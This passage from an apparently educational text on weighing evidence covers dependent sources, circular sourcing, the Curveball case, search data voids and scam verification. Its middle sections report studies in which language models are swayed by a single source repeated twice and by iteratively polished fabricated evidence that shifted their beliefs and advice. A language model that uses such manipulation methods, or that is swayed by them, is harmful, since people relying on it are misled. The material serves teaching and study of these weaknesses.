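People can see that one report depends on another and still fail to adjust for it. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people one medical and one criminal case. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of having a malignant tumour before two doctors each diagnosed one. One doctor was right 80% of the time and the other 95%. Sometimes the second doctor had read the first doctor's report. Participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at an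 average of 46 out of 100 when the second expert had read the first report and 11 when the expert had not. Yet their final probability estimates were almost the same, at 84% and 87%.

If the doctors' reports are independent, their ratios of 4 and 19 bring the odds to 4 × 19 / 9 and the credence to 0.89, close to what participants said. If the second doctor had only repeated the first, the credence should have stayed at 0.31 or 0.68, depending on which doctor went first. The answer for a doctor who reads a colleague's report and then examines the patient falls in between, but an estimate of 84% is right only if the report had very little influence. Strittmatter and colleagues describe an earlier study about a plane crash, in which people preferred independent investigators when both were equally reliable. The preference disappeared when one was more reliable than the other, which suggests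 that people struggle to allow for reliability and dependence at once.

People do better when the connection between sources is obvious and comes with a reason for concern. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) told 100 people that the historical rate of British stock market crashes was 5%, then asked how likely a crash was within six months. The average answer was 32%. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were certain the market would crash. Trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and rose as the others agreed, matching the calculation above.

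Participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. Their belief in the crash fell, and fell further if the school had a bad reputation than if it had a good one. In a second experiment, with another 100 people, Madsen and colleagues left out the school's reputation. Belief still fell among people told that the economists had shared a school, but not among those told that they had gone to different ones. A direct comparison of the two groups showed a clear difference for a likely claim about salmon numbers, but not for the unlikely crash. Few news stories mention where their experts trained, so readers would usually have to look for such a connection themselves.

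The opposite mistake is to ignore a second witness who is independent but weak. In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch asked 60 people to imagine that petty cash had gone missing, with a 50% chance that someone had stolen it. Chris, who reports 95% of real thefts and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no theft, says there was one, which should raise the credence to about 90%. Alan, who reports only 15% of real thefts but has the same false alarm rate, then agrees. Alan seems a poor witness because he misses so many thefts, but he is still 1.5 times as likely to report a theft when there was one as when there wasn't, so his report should raise the credence to 93%. Only 47% of participants said that Alan's report made a theft more likely, while 45% said it made no difference and 8% said it made a theft less likely.

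### Finding out what sources share

Sources can be connected through a document, an employer or a way of working, and each connection leaves different traces.

| What sources may share | How to look for it | What follows if they share it |
|---|---|---|
| A document or informant | Follow each source's references back to the earliest one | Count the original once |
| Wording | Search for an unusual sentence in quotation marks | One probably copied the other, or both copied a press release |
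| Errors | Compare wrong dates, misspelled names and odd details | Copying is very likely |
| Funding or motive | Find out who pays each source and what they would lose by disagreeing | Each may have worked separately but might have said the same thing anyway |
| Method or training | Compare their data, tests and assumptions | One fault could affect them all |

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared accurate statements. Two reporters who both get a date right may each have looked it up. But suppose they give the same wrong date, and a reporter working alone would make that mistake once in 1,000 articles. A copier would nearly always repeat it, so the shared mistake is about 1,000 times as likely with copying as without it. Someone who had thought there was a one in ten chance of copying should now be about 99% sure of it. Scholars of ancient texts use the same reasoning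 to work out which manuscripts a scribe copied from.

A connection between sources reduces the value of their agreement but does not always eliminate it. Olsson notes that when one witness influences another only slightly, their agreement keeps most of its corroborating effect. If a newspaper learns of a fire from a rival paper and sends a reporter who talks to the firefighters, its story is still largely new evidence. Separate funding and different wording do not prove that sources are independent, since two honest teams may have used the same flawed database.

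If Anna's four websites all lead to Wakefield's paper, she should count them as one report, which the journal has retracted. Research teams in several countries have looked for a link between vaccines and autism in the records of different children and found none. Their studies are not completely independent, because many compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children in similar ways. But a mistake in one country's records would not affect another's, so the teams' agreement is much better evidence than the websites' agreement.

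### An extra name for a German minister

Copying can also run in a circle, so that a claim ends up as a reference for itself. In February 2009, when Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was about to become Germany's economics minister, an anonymous prankster added an eleventh name, Wilhelm, to the ten first names listed for him in the German Wikipedia. The next day, the newspaper *Bild* printed the invented name on its front page, and the website of *Der Spiegel* used it too.

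When Wikipedia's editors questioned the name and asked for a source, someone supplied the *Spiegel* article. A reader who checked would then have found an encyclopedia, a well-known news magazine and a national newspaper in agreement, with the encyclopedia citing the magazine. The prankster explained what had happened on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press.

The claim that Wilhelm was one of Guttenberg's names passed as true partly because it was so specific. Several reporters who looked up his names separately would almost certainly not all add Wilhelm by mistake. Their agreement would therefore have been excellent evidence for the name if they had worked independently, and once the name turned out to be false, it was excellent evidence of copying.

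Dates can show that sourcing is circular even when no one has admitted it. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so a reader can find when someone added a claim and whether they cited a source. If they didn't, and the reference now attached to the claim was published later, that reference may derive from Wikipedia. The reader then needs a source that predates the claim's appearance there or doesn't depend on Wikipedia, which in this case could have been an official record or the minister's office.

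### Curveball

A much more serious false consensus preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Senate's intelligence committee described it in 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb gave a fuller account in 2005. The consensus began with an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on the project.

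The Germans did not give American intelligence officers regular access to the Iraqi informant known as Curveball. They passed on what he said, and the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Each report contained different details, but all of them depended on his honesty, so they could all be false if he was lying.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Curveball was the main source, though a few other informants seemed to support him. One was a defector whom an Iraqi opposition group had introduced to the Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts used the report again. Another informant had mentioned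 mobile facilities in a single report in 2001, and took it back in October 2003.

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council about the factories. He described Curveball as an eyewitness and said three other human sources confirmed the account. Listeners could not know how much depended on Curveball, or that one of the other sources had already been exposed as a fabricator.

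There had been reasons to doubt Curveball. The only American official who had met him before the war had worried about his apparent hangover. In the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence officer warned a senior CIA official that Curveball might be a fabricator. Satellite pictures showed a wall where he said trucks had driven in and out of a building, but analysts explained the wall as a possible Iraqi deception. With that explanation, the pictures could support his story but never count against it, so they had little value as a check.

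Apparent corroboration continued after the invasion. American forces found two trailers with equipment, and in May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the trailers matched Curveball's descriptions. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, later concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen for weather balloons. Investigators also learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the mobile factories, and had been abroad during an accident he said he had witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

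The 2005 commission also criticised senior officials' daily briefings, which repeated the same material so often that a handful of sources looked like many. Counting people instead of reports would have corrected that impression, but it would not have been enough, because the other defector was a separate person who apparently told a similar lie. United Nations inspectors had suspected since the 1990s that Iraq might have mobile laboratories, so a defector who wanted to be useful could have guessed that the subject would interest Western governments.

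Suppose a defector in this position has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would tell such a story 90% of the time, whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio of his report is then 0.92 / 0.72, or about 1.3. Two independent reports have a combined ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a credence of 0.3 to only 0.41. Analysts therefore needed to ask whether the sources had the same reason to tell the story, as well as whether they had spoken to each other.

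## Checking claims with search engines and AI assistants

Anna will probably check the claim about vaccines and autism by typing it into a search engine or asking an AI assistant. Either can help, but a careless search can leave a person more convinced of something false.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) showed this in five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers collected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites soon after publication, hired professional fact-checkers to rate them, and treated the most common rating as the right answer.

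In the first experiment, 3,006 people saw three articles each, and the researchers encouraged a randomly selected group to search online before deciding whether each article was true. In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. In the fifth, which had 1,677 participants, one group had to use Google, and a browser plug-in recorded the results they saw.

| Experiment | Change in share of false articles rated true | Change in share of true articles rated true |
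|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with others | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points |
| 3. Same method, some months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Same method, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points |
| 5. Google users compared with others | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

In the first experiment, people who searched were 19% more likely to believe a false article, a rise of 5.7 percentage points. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false or misleading".

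Searching also raised belief in true articles, though the gains in the second and fourth experiments could have been due to chance. So searching mostly made people more likely to believe what they read, without clearly making them better at telling true articles from false ones. It helped most with true articles from low-quality sites, where belief rose by 23 points in the fifth experiment. Most people already believed the true articles from mainstream sites, so belief in those had less room to rise.

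The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their rating, belief in them still rose after searching, but in some experiments the rise could have been due to chance. Participants also received only brief instructions on how to search, so the experiments did not test lateral reading.

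At least one study found the opposite. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, after which their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and there may have been plenty of good information about the virus online by the time of the study.

### What the searchers saw

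The recordings from the fifth experiment suggest why searching backfired. Aslett and colleagues counted a news site as unreliable if NewsGuard scored it below 60 out of 100. Among people who looked up a false article, 38% got at least one unreliable site in their top ten results, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. People were more likely to believe a false article than those who had not searched when at least a tenth of their results were unreliable, but not when all their results came from very reliable sites. This does not prove that the unreliable results changed their minds, because people who get such results may differ in other ways.

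By those percentages, finding an unreliable site in the top ten search results has a likelihood ratio of 15 / 38, or about 0.39, which would lower a credence of 0.5 to 0.28. The ratio is rough, because the unreliable site was sometimes the one that published the original article. But it suggests that a reader who finds a claim repeated on several dubious sites should usually believe it less, although many participants apparently believed it more.

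The search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of the queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results reduced the figures to 57% and 18%.

One of the false articles warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Unreliable sites appeared in the results for 63% of queries that included "engineered famine" but for none that used "famine" without "engineered." Reliable publishers had written about famine, but they had little reason to use the phrase "engineered famine."

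### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft called such gaps "data voids" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines them as search terms for which the relevant information is scarce, nonexistent, or deeply problematic. A search engine has to rank whatever exists, so anyone who publishes a few pages using a rare term can reach the top of the results. Readers rarely look past the first page. On Bing, Microsoft's search engine, they did so for fewer than 3% of queries.

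Some data voids appear with breaking news. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, knowing search engines had little else to show. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the story to "far-right media", but search results cut off the end, leaving "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". A reader who checked the rumour would have seen a well-known magazine apparently confirming it.

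Other data voids last for years. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and reached a white supremacist group's website. Golebiewski and boyd explain that almost nobody outside such groups made web pages using that phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about it and the results became more varied, so white nationalists began to promote a different phrase.

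People can plant a phrase on a radio show or in a Wikipedia article and let curious listeners or readers search for it. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people who did this built up many pages around a new term rather than trying to send everyone to one website. Someone who searches for the term may then feel that they have found several sources through their own research, when one group supplied them all.

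Even without a planted phrase, people may choose search terms that favour what they already believe. *Data Voids and Echo Chambers*, by Francesca Tripodi and Moeller, describes Tripodi's research on how people's worldviews shape their keywords, which then determine what they find. Two people who search for the same event using their own side's vocabulary can each conclude that the evidence supports them.

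### Wording a query

A good query uses words that someone who rejected the claim would also use. It names the event or subject and leaves out the accusation, the slogan and any unusual phrase from the original post. It can also name whoever would have the relevant records, such as a court or a health agency.

| Claim | Query likely to find its promoters | Better query |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | vaccine autism cover-up | childhood vaccines autism large studies |
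| The United States faces an engineered famine | engineered famine | US food supply forecast, with the year |
| An Antifa member attacked the church | Sutherland Springs Antifa | Sutherland Springs shooting sheriff statement |
| The city will ban old diesel cars | The post's own headline | The city's name, diesel, council vote |

Searching for an exact phrase is useful for tracing copies of a claim and can turn up a fact-check that quotes it. But finding the same unusual wording on other pages does not corroborate the claim.

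A neutrally worded search can't find information that nobody has published yet. In the hours after an attack, it may be best to leave the question open until the police or reporters at the scene have had time to establish the facts. But waiting doesn't always help. In the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching months after publication still raised belief in false articles. They point out that professional fact-checkers never examine most false stories.

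### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

An AI assistant gives a single answer instead of a list of pages, which can save Anna from reading a page of bad results. But it can also make it harder for her to see where the answer came from.

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members to test the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. According to DW, the German broadcaster, which took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with their sources, and 20% contained major factual errors.

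The assistants differed widely in how well they handled sources. The report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25% of any other assistant's. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three had sourcing problems in about 17% of theirs on average. The report also noted some progress since an earlier BBC test. The broadcasters are not neutral, since assistants compete with them for audiences and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. Some of the problems were missing context or opinion mixed with fact, so 45% is not the share of answers that were false.

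AI assistants did better in a more recent test. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled. All the chatbots caught the falsehood, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Overall, the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, according to Huo (2026) in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so someone who reads only the summary may be using the weaker tool.

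These results are compatible because the two tests measured different things. An assistant passed the NPR test if it avoided repeating a falsehood that NewsGuard had already identified. The EBU's journalists also checked the details of each answer and whether the cited source supported it. An assistant can correctly reject a rumour and still cite the wrong article. A test of known falsehoods also doesn't show what an assistant would do in a data void, before anyone has debunked the claim.

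Bad citations are a recurring problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news. A month before the NPR test, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were citing an outlet under European sanctions.

### Do language models prefer better sources?

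An assistant that searches the web has to combine what it finds with what its language model learned in training. Ideally it would change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Haiti in 1984, then told it that a particular news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong, with wrong figures between a third and three times the true value. The 132 news sites were real and varied in reliability and popularity.

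When a reliable site and an unreliable one gave the same figure, the models shifted their answers further toward it for the reliable site only 51 or 52% of the time (chance would give 50%). A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a source contradicted it, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic.

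Part of the problem was that the models did not use the information they had about the sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them to rate each site's reliability before answering, their ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.41. How far the models changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with the experts' at only 0.09. It is therefore worth asking an assistant to assess its sources first, but this does not replace checking them.

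The models also handled new information best on the kinds of questions they already answered well. This is a drawback when checking a surprising claim about an obscure subject, because a model is likely to be least accurate there on its own and to depend most on what it finds.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) seems at first to contradict this, because the models it tested clearly preferred some sources to others. The study gave 13 models with downloadable weights 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Each fact was attributed to an invented source, and the model had to choose one fact from each pair. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with large circulations and accounts with many followers.

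Schuster and colleagues compared kinds of source, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared real news sites with one another. A model can treat anything called a newspaper as better than a social media post and still fail to distinguish a good newspaper from a bad one. In that case it is relying on the name, and anyone can give a website the name of a newspaper.

Repetition could overturn even the preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues showed the models one table of facts from a government agency and two copies of another table from social media.

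| How the social media version appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 34 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| One table, credited to two users | 6 points |

The points are percentage points of probability. Seeing the same table twice influenced the models far more than the number of people behind it, so they were vulnerable to the simplest kind of false consensus, the repetition of a single source. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

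Both studies used simplified tasks. Schuster and colleagues did not let the models reason step by step, and Ashkinaze and colleagues supplied each claim instead of letting the model search. The most recent model in either study was GPT-5, from 2025, so newer assistants may do better. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found little improvement in source discernment between older and newer models, so the problem may remain.

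### Well-made false evidence

A dishonest website can also supply evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to false claims backed by convincing evidence. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news stories into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. It then drafted false evidence for each claim, looked for weaknesses in the evidence, and rewrote it to remove them. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief).

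| What GPT-5 saw | Obvious falsehoods | Subtle falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| With a first draft of the evidence | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| With evidence rewritten three times | 2.86 | 3.91 |

Crude evidence hardly raised belief, and it made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical of the subtle falsehoods. The rewritten evidence moved GPT-5 from disbelief to belief. Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93% across all the models, but that percentage depends on the scale running from 1 to 5 rather than starting at another number. The rise of about two points for subtle falsehoods is easier to interpret.

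One well-made piece of evidence was enough to produce most of the effect. Step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse for one model, Qwen-turbo, raising its belief scores by 23%. The evidence also changed the models' advice. When Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions, such as whether someone needed a vaccination, GPT-5's recommendations changed in 29% of cases, often from cautious to risky.

Human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and anyone who meets credible evidence should become somewhat more confident, so it would be too harsh to call the models simply gullible. The ratings covered only false claims, so they don't show whether the models would have believed true claims with genuine evidence even more. But they do suggest that an assistant's approval of an article is weak support if the assistant has no information beyond the article.

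Anna could therefore ask an assistant about vaccines and autism before showing it the institute's article. If the answer changes after the assistant reads the article, she can ask which piece of evidence changed it and check that piece herself. She could also ask what the evidence seems designed to make readers believe. When Wan and colleagues put such a description before the evidence, GPT-5's average belief in the subtle falsehoods fell from 3.91 to 2.81. This warning might also make a model doubt honest evidence, since honest authors want to persuade people too.

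### Corrected beliefs without lasting skill

Talking to an AI model can correct false beliefs. Rani and colleagues cite an earlier study led by Thomas Costello in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The conversations worked by answering people's own reasons with facts. When the model had to persuade people without counterevidence, the effect disappeared.

Rani and colleagues tested whether people also learn to spot falsehoods themselves. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions. In each, they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

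The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items that followed, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they failed to spot fakes. Accuracy before each session's conversations was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, which could be chance. People did not improve, but it is less clear that they got worse. They may have been tired after the conversations, and no comparison group did the same tasks without AI.

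The chatbot also had an advantage that no real assistant has, because Rani and colleagues started with 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and an assistant that was wrong might persuade people almost as easily.

If the chatbot's original record of 49 right out of 55 applied equally to real and fake news, a verdict of "true" would have a likelihood ratio of about 8. That would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.89, but it would raise Anna's credence of 0.02 only to 0.14. An assistant's agreement therefore isn't enough to establish a very surprising claim, even if the assistant is usually right.

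The way an assistant helps may affect what people learn. In one study, participants whose chatbot guided them with questions tended to do worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards. The finding was exploratory, and the correlation was only 0.29. Someone who wants to stay good at judging claims could write down their own judgment and reasons before asking an assistant.

### From the answer to the document

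An assistant is most useful for finding documents, which a person can then judge in the usual way. Anna might ask for the findings of large studies on childhood vaccines and autism, with links to the studies. An assistant can find a paper whose title she would not have guessed, or translate one from Danish. It can also explain a statistical method well enough for her to follow the results.

Anna then needs to open the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do this. She should check that each page exists, is the document the assistant described, and contains a passage that supports the answer. A link to a news story about a study does not count as a link to the study. If the assistant can't provide a document, she should treat its answer as a report from a source whose access to the facts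 she can't confirm.

Asking several assistants may not add much evidence. If three of them say a claim is true and all cite the same web page, Anna should count that page once, like any other copied report. If they cite different pages, those pages may still draw on the same original source. If they cite nothing, their agreement may come from training on much the same text.

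## Scams and other messages that demand action before checking

Anna can take a week to check the vaccine post because she loses nothing by waiting. Fraudsters try to convince their victims that waiting would be a disaster.

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number one morning in May. A man said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter in a panic, telling her mother that she loved her and was sorry. The sound cut off. The man asked whether anyone else was there, ordered Del Mastro not to speak, and told her to get dressed and leave the house at once.

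She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Finally, he told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When she couldn't see her there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

Fraudsters have also fooled people whose job is to handle payments. In 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to get money or passwords. But he put his doubts aside after joining a video call where the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded right, and he paid out HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. He discovered that everyone else on the call was fake only when he later checked with head office.

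The Arup worker was right to be suspicious and to look for confirmation, but he looked for it on a call that the fraudsters had arranged. The same group of criminals had faked all the colleagues he recognised, so their agreement did not count as confirmation from several independent people.

### What each part of a scam prevents

Most urgent scams combine the same five elements, and each element blocks a different check. The examples in the table come mainly from two accounts of scammers who pose as grandchildren, one by Wu, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and one by CyberSec24, *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026).

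| Element | How it appears in a family-emergency scam | Check it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | The caller speaks softly or gives an excuse for sounding different | Treating odd details as a warning |
| Trusted identity | A cloned voice, and family details from social media | Judging the caller as a stranger |
| Urgency | The money for bail has to arrive now | Looking anything up |
| Secrecy | A "gag order", or a plea not to tell the parents | Asking someone who knows where the grandchild is |
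| Controlled channel | The caller stays on the line, or hands over to a fake lawyer | Hearing from anyone outside the fraud |

Scammers also choose payment methods that are hard to reverse, such as gift cards, cryptocurrency or a courier who collects cash at the door. A victim who discovers the scam after paying will therefore struggle to get the money back.

Doubting the caller would not have been enough to protect Del Mastro. Suppose she had counted her daughter's death as a loss of only $10 million. By the rule for when the car owner should sell, she should have paid the $5,400 if she thought there was even a 1 in 1,800 chance that the kidnapping was real. A frightened parent can therefore have good reason to pay on a claim that is almost certainly false. An easy check would have saved her, but the caller's orders not to speak and to keep moving made it seem dangerous.

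### How much money people lose

People filed 1,008,597 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026). They reported losing about $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
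| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | 135 | $30 million |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | 574 | $19 million |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| Impersonating the government | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7 million |
| All types, including others | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a trusted contact's account to redirect a payment. Family-emergency scams of the kind that use cloned voices accounted for just over $5 million of the AI-related losses, far less than investment fraud.

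The AI figures count complaints that mention AI, so they leave out victims who never realised that a voice was cloned. They could also include someone who lost money to a fake company that only claimed to trade with AI. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, compared with 2.2% of the FBI's complaints.

The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. The FTC's database recorded $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, but it includes reports from the FBI, so adding that figure to the FBI's total would count some losses twice.

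| Estimate of American losses | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| Gallup survey of adults | 2025 | $68 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | $148.2 billion |
| FTC's upper estimate | 2024 | $195.9 billion |

These estimates differ partly because nobody knows how much money people lost in scams they didn't report. If people report large losses more often than small ones, multiplying all reported losses by the same factor will give too high a total. The FTC's estimates of 2024 losses among Americans aged 60 and over ranged from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The estimate in the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) builds on the FBI's figures, so it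 does not independently confirm them. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended a single government-wide estimate, but the FBI disagreed.

### Checking through a separate channel

The first step is to end the contact, without clicking any links or ringing any numbers in the message. Someone who is too frightened to hang up can use a second phone or write a note to a person nearby.

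The next step is to contact the person or firm through a number or address that one already has. The FTC (2023) advises people who get such a call to look up the relative's number themselves and to call another family member. If a cloned voice sounds exactly like the daughter, the voice has a likelihood ratio of 1. Calling her still works, because the criminal didn't choose the number and can't answer her phone.

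A call to check a request has to be an outgoing one, because scammers can fake the name or number shown on an incoming call. Criminals occasionally take over a phone number by deceiving the phone company, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025. Hacked email accounts are a more common problem. If a criminal controls a supplier's account, a reply to the supplier's usual address will reach the criminal, so it is safer to check an emailed request by phone.

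If nobody answers, the result is less clear. Suppose Del Mastro had thought there was a 0.05 chance that the kidnapping was real, and that her daughter would miss 30% of calls on an ordinary working day but all of them if kidnapped. An unanswered call would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, and raise her credence to about 0.15. She should then ring her daughter's workplace and friends, who might know where her daughter was.

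Families can also agree on a secret word in advance, as the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun recommends in Arshad's article. A voice clone can copy how someone speaks but not a word they have never used in public. If a real relative in trouble would remember the word 80% of the time and a scammer would guess it once in 1,000 tries, the right word has a likelihood ratio of 800 in favor of the caller being the relative. A wrong answer has a ratio of about 0.2, which is a strong warning but not proof of fraud, so the family should still try to reach the person.

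A family that hasn't agreed on a code word can ask a question that only the real relative could answer, as the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth suggests. Asking for the name of a pet or school is a poor choice, because a scammer may have found it on social media.

Businesses can require a second person to approve any large payment or change of bank details. This helps most when the second approver checks the request separately. At Arup, a second approver who had only joined the same video call would have seen the same fake colleagues. Suppose each approver would miss 20% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the frauds will get past both. If, half the time, the second approver accepts the first's decision without checking, 12% will.

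Two linked cases in the FBI's report show how a separate check can stop a payment. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the firm handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. After the victim complained, the FBI worked with the banks to freeze the money.

The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier case, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the instructions were genuine. They were not, and the city's bank recalled the payment. A second approver should ask whether the instructions are genuine before the money is sent.

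Someone who has already paid should call their bank immediately and then report the fraud. In 2025, the FBI tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers soon after they happened, and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. The share of money frozen across all frauds is probably much lower, since many victims find out too late for the FBI to try to stop the transfer.

### Frauds that last for months

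In a long investment or romance fraud, calling a familiar number does not help, because the fraudster gave the victim that number. The person the victim thinks they know may not exist. The victim has plenty of time to check, but much of the evidence they find comes from the fraudster.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, or about $117,000 per complaint. According to the FBI, the scammers make contact by text message, on social media or through a dating app, then move the conversation to a private messaging service. They often introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts and a fake trading platform, where the victim's balance appears to grow. They may offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

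A growing balance on a website that the fraudster runs is not evidence of a real profit, and steady growth should worry the investor. Suppose an honest investment rises in 60% of months, independently of what happened the month before. It would rise six months in a row only about 5% of the time, but a fake platform can show six rises whenever it likes. Six straight gains would then lower the credence that the platform is honest from 0.5 to 0.04. (A careful fraudster could avoid this by inventing a few losses.)

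A small successful withdrawal is weak evidence that a platform is honest, even though real money arrives, because some fraudsters allow one early on. Paying someone $200 is a good investment for a criminal who hopes to take $50,000. If an honest platform would pay 99% of small withdrawals and a fraudulent one 80%, a successful withdrawal is only about 1.2 times as likely on the honest platform. Further small withdrawals add little evidence, since a fraudster who paid the first will probably pay the next.

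A demand for money before a withdrawal is much more informative. An honest broker may deduct a fee from the balance but has little reason to ask for a new payment first. If 1% of honest platforms and 70% of fraudulent ones would make this demand, its likelihood ratio is 1/70, which lowers a credence of 0.9 that the platform is honest to 0.11. But the victim has usually handed over the money by then.

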